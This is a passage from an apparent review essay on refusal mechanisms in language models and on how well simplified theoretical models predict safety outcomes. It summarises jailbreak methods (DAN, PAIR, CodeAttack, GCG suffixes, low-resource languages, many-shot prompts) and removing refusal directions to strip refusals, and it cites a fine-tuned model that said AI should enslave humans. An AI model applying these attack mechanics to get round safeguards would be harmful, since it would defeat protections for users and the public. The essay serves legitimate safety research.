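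Several directions came close to this standard and affected refusal much more than random directions did, though each new one tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more compliance, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the original direction. This is good evidence of more than one mechanism. But the search trained every direction towards the same target answers, which came from models steered along the original direction. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

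### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The safety theorem uses the same score to measure harm and to determine refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model can represent harmfulness separately from refusal. In a chat model, a few template tokens follow the user's request and mark where the answer should begin. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

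When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but those for accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations seem to reflect harmfulness at the earlier token and whether the model will refuse at the later one. Zhao and colleagues reported a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2.

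Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two directions. The researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong post about the paper objected that answering "No" is not the same as refusing to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may simply promote words associated with refusal, which in this test include "No". That would explain why adding the direction to a harmful request changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". The experiment shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves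 the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because a push towards "No" could hide such a change.

Jailbreaks also differ in how they affect the two readings. In *HARC* (2026), a role-play jailbreak called DAN lowered the refusal reading but left the harmfulness reading intact. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, lowered the harmfulness reading but raised the refusal reading. CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, lowered both. CodeAttack is closest to the theorem, in which wrapping lowers a single score that both measures harm and determines refusal. PAIR fits the theorem worst, because the model can comply even though its refusal reading is active.

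A single threshold may explain some other failures. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated 385 harmful prompts into many languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% of them in languages with plentiful training text, such as English and Spanish, and with over 70% on average in languages with less. A linear classifier could still use the model's activations to tell harmful from harmless prompts in Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, even under conditions where the model often complied. The paper concludes that the model detects the harm, but that the signal along the refusal direction is too weak to cross the threshold. This is plausible, although the model may not use the information that the classifier finds.

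### Eleven categories of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for instance because they lack an ability or the request is incomplete. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. For each category, they averaged the activations on 32 prompts that a model should decline and subtracted the average for 32 benign prompts.

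The first column of numbers below gives the cosine between each category's direction and the general safety direction in Gemma. The other columns give the share of each category's 47 prompts that each model still refused after the researchers removed a direction derived from safety prompts.

| Category | Cosine with general safety | Gemma still refused | Llama still refused | Qwen still refused |
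|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1 | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Safety concerns (from another dataset) | 0.66 | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| XSTest, a test of unnecessary refusals | 0.63 | 4% | 30% | 6% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 0.31 | 45% | 49% | 28% |
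| Tasks the model can't do | 0.30 | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.23 | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 34% | 11% | 15% |

The cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95, so the differences between categories are not just noise.

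However, a cosine of about 0.5 is weak evidence that two categories share a refusal mechanism. Ten of the 11 directions subtract an average drawn from the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose a and b are the average activations for two unrelated categories, c is the benign average, and all three vectors are orthogonal and of equal length. Then

$$\cos(a-c,\;b-c)=\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\sqrt2\,\lVert c\rVert\cdot\sqrt2\,\lVert c\rVert}=\frac12$$

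so subtracting the same benign average is enough to produce a cosine of 0.5. The effects of adding and removing the directions are more informative.

Joad and colleagues tested steering on 100 prompts that models should refuse and 100 benign ones, chosen so that the unsteered models refused half of each group. With strong steering along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% of the benign ones. They conclude that the directions act as one shared control, with nearly identical trade-offs between wanted and unwanted refusals.

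When a model refuses almost everything, though, refusal rates can't differ much between directions. At a lower strength, two directions each led Gemma to refuse 95% of the prompts it should refuse, but it refused 38% of benign prompts with the direction for treating the model as a person and 65% with the XSTest direction. The trade-offs are therefore less uniform than the results for strong steering suggest. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect on either rate.

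The direction also affected the reason the model gave for refusing. With the direction for treating the model as a person, Gemma cited its limitations as an AI in all of its sampled refusals. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was not capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it described the request as unclear in 76% of its refusals. The pattern was weaker in Llama. With two of the four non-safety directions, safety was still its most common reason for refusing, at 48% of refusals each.

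*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly found separate directions for refusing because of missing knowledge and refusing because of safety. Adding either direction generally made the model refuse more often, but it gave different reasons in each case. The size of the effect varied considerably between model families.

Removing the safety direction separated the categories more clearly. In Gemma, it eliminated most refusals in the safety categories but left 34 to 45% of those in the four non-safety categories at the bottom of the table. Joad and colleagues report that roughly 30 to 50% remained across the three models, although the figure for incomplete requests was only 11% in Llama and 15% in Qwen. The results for Llama and Qwen are also harder to interpret because the prompts were ones Gemma had originally refused, and the other two models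 may have answered some of them even without the intervention. The division between safety and non-safety categories is not clean, since the figure for one safety category in Llama was 43%.

According to the paper's main results, a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories also removed 70 to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. In the appendix, those figures are for directions built from more selectively chosen prompts. Directions built from an even mixture removed only 35 to 46% on average, so this part of the evidence for a shared refusal mechanism is weaker than it first appears.

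Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for components that the categories share. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 16,384. Adding the average of a category's ten most distinctive features usually increased refusals in Gemma, while random features had much weaker effects. In the layer used for steering, any two categories shared at least 767 of their 1,000 most distinctive features. The categories may therefore combine many of the same features in different proportions. But features far down such a long list may barely distinguish refused prompts from accepted ones.

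### How one control can work on several mechanisms

A model can have a single control for refusal even if several mechanisms contribute to it. Suppose a model has separate readings for harm, inability and missing information, adds them together and refuses if the total is at least 1. These invented numbers show what happens when a researcher sets the harm reading to zero:

| Request | Harm | Inability | Missing information | Total | Total without harm |
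|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a threatening letter | 1.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.3 (refuses) | 0.1 (complies) |
| Secretly record a neighbour | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 (refuses) | 0.8 (complies) |
| Describe your childhood | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 (refuses) | 1.3 (refuses) |
| Translate the attached page | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 (refuses) | 1.2 (refuses) |

Adding 1 to any of the three readings makes the model refuse every request, so an experiment that only counts refusals can't distinguish the readings. If the largest reading determines the explanation, the three additions produce different kinds of refusal. Removing the harm reading leaves some refusals in place, which is roughly what happened in Gemma.

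The same experiments could give similar results in a model that has no total and refuses whenever any one reading reaches 1. Adding a direction shows that it is enough to cause a refusal, but researchers have to remove it to find out whether refusals depend on it. In Gemma, removing the safety direction also eliminated more than half of the non-safety refusals. A common total would explain this, but so would superposition, since removing one direction also removes part of any direction that overlaps with it.

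### When the model writes its reasoning first

Whether a reasoning model refuses can also depend on the reasoning it has already written. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model away from refusing. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original chain of thought and 70% when they deleted it, so the written reasoning had been supporting the refusal. When the model wrote new reasoning while being steered, that text preserved about half of the effect after the steering stopped.

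The result supports the theorem's assumption that earlier reasoning influences a later refusal. It also means that a reading at one token misses part of what determines the answer, because the model attends to its earlier text again as it writes. Ri and colleagues could predict refusals fairly well from activations at the first token of thinking. Early activations can therefore predict the outcome well without being enough to control it.

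### Answers between compliance and refusal

Most of these experiments classify each answer as either a refusal or compliance. Arditi and colleagues used two measures, one for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", and one for harmful content. These can give different results, because an answer can start with an apology and then give dangerous instructions, or comply with a harmful request without including anything useful.

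People don't always agree on what counts as a refusal either. When three researchers working with Joad and colleagues labelled 450 answers, they disagreed on about 11% of them. They typically disagreed about answers that asked for clarification, or that stated a limitation and then offered partial help. The automatic judge in the steering experiments counted such answers as refusals.

OpenAI made partial help an explicit goal of safety training for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously.

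The new training teaches a model to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives only general guidance, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores the answer's helpfulness h and another its safety s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r=h\times s$$

A detailed but clearly dangerous answer has s = 0, so it scores 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 scores 0.1, and safe general guidance with h = 0.6 scores 0.6.

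These answers vary in both safety and helpfulness, so they don't fit on one scale from compliance to refusal. A bare refusal can be as safe as one that suggests useful alternatives, but less helpful. Two partial answers can be equally helpful even though only one contains a dangerous detail. *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a similar separation inside the model, using steering to add explanations and alternatives while trying to preserve the decision to refuse.

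In OpenAI's tests on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair that differed only in the safety method. Safe completions improved safety on prompts with unclear intent. On malicious prompts, safety was similar overall but slightly lower for those about illegal activity. Safe answers to malicious prompts became more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale.

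The unsafe answers also differed in severity. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Two models with the same attack success rate could therefore pose very different risks. A language model graded these answers, but human reviewers without access to OpenAI's policy also judged the safe-completion models to be at least as safe and more helpful on requests related to illegal behaviour.

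### Safety arguments that need more than one number

Some safety arguments need only one effective direction. For example, Arditi and colleagues argue that safety training gives little protection once someone has access to a model's weights. Finding other refusal mechanisms weakens this argument only if they keep the model refusing after an attack. One direction may also be enough for a developer who wants to increase refusals, provided they measure how many harmless requests the model then declines.

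A single number can also detect harmful requests, but it should measure harmfulness rather than refusal, because a jailbreak may suppress refusal without suppressing the model's internal signal of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the activations that reflect harmfulness. On persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, it classified 75% of prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

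If a defence protects only the original refusal direction, an attacker may be able to use another direction in the cone. Testing such a defence requires searching for directions again after it is installed.

The safety theorem needs at least separate variables for recognising harm and refusing. Suppose a jailbreak with k harmless concepts dilutes the harm reading as before, but also lowers the refusal score directly by an amount s. With the theorem's other assumptions unchanged, the model refuses if

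$$\frac{\delta+\eta\,t\,(1-\delta)}{k+1}-s\;\ge\;\delta$$

With δ = 0.2, η = 0.1 and four harmless concepts, the original theorem requires ten safety steps. If s = 0.1, the model needs 17. The number still grows linearly with k, but a developer can no longer calculate it just by counting harmless concepts, because s could differ between a role-play and a piece of code. If a jailbreak cuts the connection between recognising harm and refusing, no amount of reasoning about harm will lead to a refusal.

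Even a complete theory of when models refuse would not predict how much harm a jailbreak can cause. The harm also depends on what the model reveals when it doesn't fully refuse, including in partial answers.

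## How safety predictions from simplified models have fared

The plausibility of a simplified model's assumptions does not establish whether its predictions are correct, so the predictions themselves need to be tested, preferably on language models.

### The suffix-length law

According to the law that Fu and colleagues proposed, adversarial training on suffixes of length about √M protects against suffixes of length M. If attackers made their suffixes four times as long, developers would only have to double the length of the suffixes they train on. This would save computing time, because searching for long suffixes is slow.

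The law comes from the regression task. A prompt contains N ordinary examples, then M examples that an attacker has altered, and finally the query. The attacker can move each altered input by at most ε but can't change its label, and tries to maximize the error on the query. The limit ε plays the role of a fixed vocabulary, which limits the tokens a real suffix can use. A model with one layer of linear attention is trained against suffixes of length M_train and then tested against suffixes of length M_test.

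Solving for the worst attack at every moment of training is too hard, so Fu and colleagues replaced the training loss with a surrogate, a larger quantity that they could minimise exactly. Suppose the inputs have d independent standard Gaussian entries. The layer then learns to take a gradient step of some size a, and the surrogate loss is

$$\tilde L(a)=2d\,\big[c(M)\,a^2-2a+1\big],\qquad c(M)=1+\frac{d+1}{N+M}+\frac{\varepsilon^2 d\,M^2}{(N+M)^2}$$

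with M = M_train. Training ends at a = 1/c(M_train). The first two terms of c also appear in the best step size without an attack. The third comes from the attack, and it makes the step smaller as the training suffixes get longer.

For this trained layer, the error under attack is at most

$$2d\left[\frac{c(M_{\text{test}})}{c(M_{\text{train}})^2}+1\right]$$

Fu and colleagues assume that ε is about √d and that neither suffix is much longer than the rest of the prompt. Where the attack term dominates, c grows roughly as M², so the fraction is proportional to M_test²/M_train⁴. This is the fourth power of √M_test/M_train, so the bound stays the same if the training length grows in proportion to the square root of the attack length.

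The bound is very loose, though. It never falls below 2d, while a layer that always predicts zero, and so is immune to attack, has an error of only d/2. The trained layer is not far from always predicting zero. For 20-entry inputs, 40 ordinary examples, ten altered ones and ε² = 20, the formula gives a step size of 0.06, compared with 0.70 for ε = 0. Even without an attack, the layer's average prediction is then only 6% of the right answer. Some of this shrinkage comes from the surrogate, which overstates the damage an attack can do. But in this simplified model, robustness comes largely from ignoring the examples. A language model made robust in the same way would be useless. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues add ordinary instructions to their language models' training data.

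### The test on language models

Fu and colleagues trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to resist attack suffixes from GCG, a search method that uses the model's gradients. They used six suffix lengths in training, from 5 to 50 tokens, and eight in the attacks, from 5 to 120 tokens, which gives 48 combinations for each model and attack. Besides GCG, they tried four suffix attacks that the models had not seen in training.

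For GCG, the attack success rate rose with √M_test/M_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. The results for the other attacks were mixed, as these two models show:

| Attack | Correlation for Qwen2.5-7B | Correlation for Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| BEAST | 0.58 | 0.26 (not significant) |
| GCQ | 0.72 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| AmpleGCG | −0.24 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |
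| Zhu's AutoDAN | 0.16 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) |

Fu and colleagues explain the weak correlations for AmpleGCG and AutoDAN as a floor effect. Adversarial training reduced the success of these attacks to nearly zero in most cases, leaving little variation for suffix length to explain, so these results can't support the law. For BEAST and GCQ, Fu and colleagues suggest that training against a single attack may not generalise well to others.

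The practical advice to train on short suffixes does better than the theory behind it. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffix attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. Training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes, compared with 20.4 hours with 50-token ones. Longer training suffixes gave no clear benefit against PAIR, an attack that doesn't use a suffix. PAIR succeeded against Vicuna 84% of the time before adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after 50-token ones.

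### Whether the test can identify a square root

A high correlation with √M_test/M_train is not strong evidence for the square root, because other exponents would probably give correlations nearly as high. A new calculation from the list of lengths shows that, across the 48 combinations, √M_test/M_train has a correlation of 0.96 with M_test/M_train and 0.97 with the version that uses a fourth root. A law under which the training length must grow in proportion to the attack length would therefore fit the data about equally well. The two laws differ little for short suffixes, but to defend against suffixes 100 times as long, a developer would need training suffixes 10 times as long under the square-root law and 100 times as long under the proportional law.

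The same experiments allow a sharper test between the square-root and proportional laws. Under the square-root law, the attack success rate should be about the same for models trained on attacks of 5, 10 and 20 tokens when they are attacked with 5, 20 and 80 tokens respectively, because √M_test/M_train is 0.45 in each case. Under the proportional law, the success rates should instead match at attack lengths of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. Researchers could also fit both exponents freely and report the range of values that the data allow.

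### Attacks designed for linear transformers

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved that an attacker can make a trained linear attention layer output any chosen number by replacing one example in a regression prompt. They also tested whether standard transformers share this weakness.

In the earlier worked example, the labels are 2 and −1, and the layer predicts 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 for the query (1, 1). An attacker who wants it to predict 10 can change the second label to 18, since 0.5 × (2 + 18) = 10. The attacker can also leave the label at −1 and change the second input to (−9, −9), whose dot product with the query is −18. The layer has no mechanism for detecting that either example is an outlier.

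Anwar and colleagues then trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, which includes softmax and feed-forward layers, on the same regression task and found that they were vulnerable too. When the researchers searched for attacks on an eight-layer model directly, altering a single input brought its prediction close to the attacker's target. Attacks on the labels usually had to change several, whereas changing one is enough for the linear layer.

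But the attacks calculated from the theorem increased these models' error without bringing their predictions close to the target. So the theorem correctly suggested that standard transformers would be fragile, but it did not give the inputs that would control their predictions. Anwar and colleagues take the attacks' failure as evidence that standard transformers don't learn by a single step of gradient descent. Attacks also transferred poorly between these models and ordinary least squares, the other algorithm researchers had proposed they might implement.

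Attacks often failed to transfer even between two standard transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. They transferred well between models with three or six layers and worse between larger ones. If large models with the same architecture and training data respond so differently to an attack, no single simplified model can predict how all of them will respond.

In these experiments, adversarial training against three altered examples also made models considerably more robust to seven. This agrees with the idea that training on short attacks helps against longer ones, but it provides little evidence about the exponent.

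None of these transformers had been trained on text. Language models do have a weakness of this general kind. In earlier work cited by Anwar and colleagues, adversarial tokens in a prompt's examples made language models produce outputs the attacker chose. But that work came before the theorem and didn't test its formula. Fu and colleagues also object that the theorem assumes an attacker can change an example without limit, which isn't possible with tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

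### The cost of steering

Steering a model towards refusal or honesty usually makes it worse at other tasks. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived bounds on the benefit and the cost. They measure alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of answering a question correctly. If r is the steering strength and B₀ the alignment without steering, then

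$$B(r)\;\ge\;\tanh\!\big(\kappa\,r+\operatorname{arctanh}B_0\big)$$

The constant κ measures how well steering separates aligned from misaligned answers in the last layer. With B₀ = −0.5 and κ = 1, the bound reaches 0 at a steering strength of about 0.55, and it reaches 0.96 at a strength of 2.5.

For helpfulness, Wolf and colleagues assume that steering adds random noise to the scores of answers to unrelated questions. Noise raises some wrong answers and lowers others, but softmax takes exponentials, so the increases count for more than the decreases. In simplified form, if P₀ is the original probability of a correct answer, the bound is

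$$P(r)\;\le\;\frac{P_0}{P_0+(1-P_0)\left(1+\tfrac12\,s^2r^2\right)}$$

where s measures the noise. (The full bound has further constants that make it looser.) With P₀ = 0.8 and s = 0.5, it falls to 0.78 at a strength of 1, 0.69 at 2.5 and 0.49 at 5. The gain in alignment is roughly linear at first and the loss of helpfulness quadratic, so a little steering should be worth its cost.

To test this, Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist answers, and its chat version towards harmful and racist ones. Alignment followed the predicted S-shaped curve, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell along a roughly parabolic one. At a steering strength of 2.5, the measure of the steered behaviour had changed sign, while accuracy had fallen only moderately. Wolf and colleagues also tested coding ability and Llama 3.1 8B.

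The curves contained adjustable constants, though, including κ and s. Fitting κ to the alignment measurements gave 0.5 to 3, while estimating it from the activations gave only 0.1 to 0.4. For s, fitting gave 0.33 to 0.66 and direct estimates gave 0.1 to 0.4. A developer who calculated the effect of steering from the activations could therefore be off by a factor of several.

The quadratic shape is also weak evidence for the noise assumption. Any smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its peak, so the loss will be quadratic at first whenever the unsteered model performs best, whether or not the noise assumption holds.

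In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) make predictions from a simplified model with no attention. Every context has its own freely adjustable vector, a matrix turns this vector into scores for the next token, and a concept is a set of tokens. They assume perfect training, so any small change to the vectors can only increase the average prediction error, and the increase starts out quadratic. They also predict that as steering gets stronger, most tokens become more likely and then less likely, while the probability of the whole concept follows an S-shaped curve.

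They tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including evil, lying and sycophancy. The prediction error was consistently U-shaped around zero, and the probabilities of most of the tokens they tracked rose and then fell. The probability of the concept mostly followed an S-shape, with exceptions where the model started to produce mainly punctuation. The simplified model's prediction of which tokens dominate under very strong steering was generally right for steering in the final layer but not in intermediate ones.

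At high steering strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues had to put back a step that the simplified model omits, in which a transformer rescales its last vector before choosing a token. A long enough steering vector almost completely determines the rescaled vector. They proved that the output then no longer depends on the prompt, and the experiments confirmed that the prediction error levels off. This undermines a stronger claim by Wolf and colleagues, that enough steering guarantees an aligned response to any attack, because the rescaling limits how far the token scores can move and the model no longer responds to the question.

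*Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a third explanation, that usefulness falls because steering moves activations away from the region where the model normally works. Its decay curve typically explains over 97% of the variation in usefulness. Researchers can't tell from a good fit which of the three explanations is right, because all three account for similar curves.

### Suppressed behaviour that returns

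In a many-shot jailbreak, the prompt contains dozens or hundreds of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for how quickly such examples work. They start from the Bayesian account described earlier, in which a model infers the task from the examples. With two tasks, one harmful (h) and one safe (s), the probability it gives to the next harmful answer after n examples is

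$$p_n=\frac{\rho_h\,p_h^{\,Kn+1}+\rho_s\,p_s^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_h\,p_h^{\,Kn}+\rho_s\,p_s^{\,Kn}}$$

Here ρ_h and ρ_s are the prior probabilities of the two tasks, p_h and p_s are the probabilities of a harmful answer under each, and K measures how much the model learns from each example.

If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.8 under the harmful task and 0.2 under the safe one, and K = 1, each example multiplies the odds of the harmful task by four. Four examples then raise a prior probability of 1% to 72%. If safety training cuts the prior a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the attacker needs only 3.3 more examples to reach the same odds, because 4 to the power of 3.3 is about 100. Safety training that changes only the prior therefore delays a many-shot jailbreak but doesn't prevent it.

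Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Given the first 5% of each learning curve, it predicted the rest with an average error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for a simple power law and 8.1% for a logistic curve. But further training on one favoured type of sequence changed both the prior and the probabilities that the models gave to examples of the other types. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, had broader effects. The idea that safety training leaves a model's knowledge unchanged is therefore only approximately true, even in these small models.

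On seven instruction-tuned language models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula had no clear advantage. Its average error was 16.3%, compared with 16.0% for the logistic curve, 16.4% for a modified power law and 16.8% for a simple power law. The logistic curve's small lead over the Bayesian formula was statistically significant, but most other differences were not. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

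The most safety-relevant comparison was between Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. According to the fitted formula, tuning lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behaviour back. Many-shot jailbreaking was already known, so its success was not a new prediction. The claim that tuning changes only the prior is newer, but it depends on interpreting constants fitted to one pair of models.

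Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, extended the Bayesian account to steering. They propose that examples provide evidence for a concept while steering changes its prior, so the two effects should add up in the log-odds. In simplified form, with N examples and steering strength m,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+a\,m+\gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

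where a, b, γ and α are constants to fit. Because p is an S-shaped function of the log-odds, a small increase in steering or a few more examples can change the behaviour abruptly. A model that looks safe with 20 harmful examples could fail with 40.

Researchers tested a simplified model's predictions with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They fitted the model's constants at some steering strengths and predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answers at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The researchers also ran tests on two other language models of similar size.

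This is a stronger result than a good fit to the data used to fit the formula, and the additive form could easily have been wrong. However, Bigelow and colleagues chose tasks for which they expected both examples and steering to work well, and for which 128 examples would be enough to reach nearly 100%. The held-out data also came from the same questions, with different steering strengths. These results don't show whether the formula can predict when a model will write out dangerous instructions, as opposed to answering yes or no.

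### A comparison from outside safety

Research on model architecture provides an example of a more demanding test. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) used artificial tasks and models with fewer than 100 million parameters to predict which designs would work best. One prediction was that "Canon layers", which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, would improve transformers. He then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens of text, and the predictions largely held. In every setting, the worst transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score on 13 benchmarks than the best one without them. The layers also let a simple gated form of linear attention match the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet. However, the linear models could not reliably retrieve a fact from a 500-token prompt, a weakness that did not show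 up in the benchmark scores. This work differs from most safety theory because the predictions came before the large experiment and the small models kept the components under study, with only the size and the data simplified.

### Thirteen predictions and their outcomes

The table below covers works examined in detail in this section or an earlier one. A work qualifies if it uses a simplified model, either a theorem or a small trained network, that implies something safety-relevant about language models, or if it proposes something that such a model assumes. Each work gets one row, for its main prediction. Formulas that researchers only fitted to measurements don't qualify, so the table leaves out *Why Steering Works*. It also leaves out Allen-Zhu's work, because its predictions are not about safety.

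Only tests on models trained on ordinary text count. "Held" means the measurements had the predicted form in most of the models tested. "Held in part" means the general direction was right, but the specific form was wrong in places, was not tested, or did no better than an unrelated formula. "Untested" means none of these works measured the predicted quantity in a language model.

| Prediction | Source | Test on language models | Outcome |
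|---|---|---|---|
| Training on suffixes of length √M protects against length M | Fu and colleagues | Five models, five suffix attacks | Held in part |
| One altered example can force any output | Anwar and colleagues | None; the transformers had learned only regression | Untested |
| Steering brings a linear gain in alignment and a quadratic loss of helpfulness | Wolf and colleagues | Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B | Held in part |
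| The error from weak steering grows with the square of its strength | Taimeskhanov and colleagues | Eleven models | Held |
| Safety training lowers only the prior of unsafe behaviour | Arora and colleagues | Seven models; one compared before and after tuning | Held in part |
| Steering and examples add up in the log-odds | Bigelow and colleagues | Three models, with held-out steering strengths | Held |
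| Safety steps must grow in proportion to harmless wrapping | Wei and colleagues | Shares of safety text, not numbers of steps | Untested |
| A model can correct itself by comparing rated attempts | Wang and colleagues | Self-checks against jailbreaks in two models | Held in part |
| Learning from a prompt works like fine-tuning | Dai and colleagues | Comparisons with fine-tuned models | Failed |
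| Attention layers take gradient steps on the examples in a prompt | von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues | No experiment isolated such a step | Untested |
| Overlaps between token directions shrink in proportion to width | Liu and colleagues | Four model families | Held |
| Damage from fine-tuning grows with the fourth power of time | Springer and colleagues | Overlap scores, but not growth over time | Untested |
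| A single direction controls refusal | Arditi and colleagues | 13 models, then searches for other directions | Held in part |

Three predictions held, five held in part, one failed and four are untested. Some of these verdicts are debatable. For example, a more generous reader could count self-correction as a success, because self-checking made both models safer. None of the works contains a systematic count of such predictions to check this one against.

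The three successful predictions all concern smooth averages over many prompts or tokens, and none involves an attacker searching for the worst case. Two of them, the quadratic loss and the shrinking overlaps, were also fairly easy to get right, for the reasons given earlier. The predictions that a developer could use to set a safety margin, such as those about the length of training suffixes, the amount of safety reasoning or the speed of damage from fine-tuning, are untested or only partly confirmed.

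### Who runs the tests

Three of the nine tested predictions were right, but this does not estimate how often simplified models are right in general, because the thirteen works were chosen to illustrate an argument and are not a random sample. The published record is also probably more favourable than the full record would be, because researchers usually test their own theories and may never publish one that fails its first experiment.

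A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 20 groups each derive a prediction, and six are right. If all the successes appear in print but only one in five of the failures does, readers will see six successes and about three failures. The success rate will appear to be about 68%, when it is actually 30%.

The table gives some reason for concern because, in six of the nine tested cases, the only evidence comes from the researchers who proposed the prediction, and none of those six failed. The one prediction that failed looked successful in the experiments of the researchers who proposed it, but Deutch and colleagues and Shen and colleagues found evidence against it. Findings from other groups also complicated the account of refusal as a single direction and the results of Wei and colleagues' training method.

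Researchers can also make a theory look successful without hiding anything, by fitting its constants after seeing the data or by choosing tasks that suit it. Several of the tests above involve one or both. In a fairer test, researchers would fix the formula and its constants in advance, name the rival formulas, and let another group choose the models and attacks.

### Discoveries that theory did not predict

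A count of theorists' predictions leaves out the important findings they failed to predict. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans.

None of the works in the table that came out before this discovery predicted it. The Bayesian account can accommodate it afterwards, if we suppose that the insecure code raised the prior of a generally malicious persona. But the formula of Arora and colleagues takes the list of tasks as given, and does not determine whether insecure code and hostile advice belong to the same task. Crediting simplified models with predicting this finding would require a theory, published before February 2025, that specified which kinds of narrow training would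 have effects that spread to other behavior.
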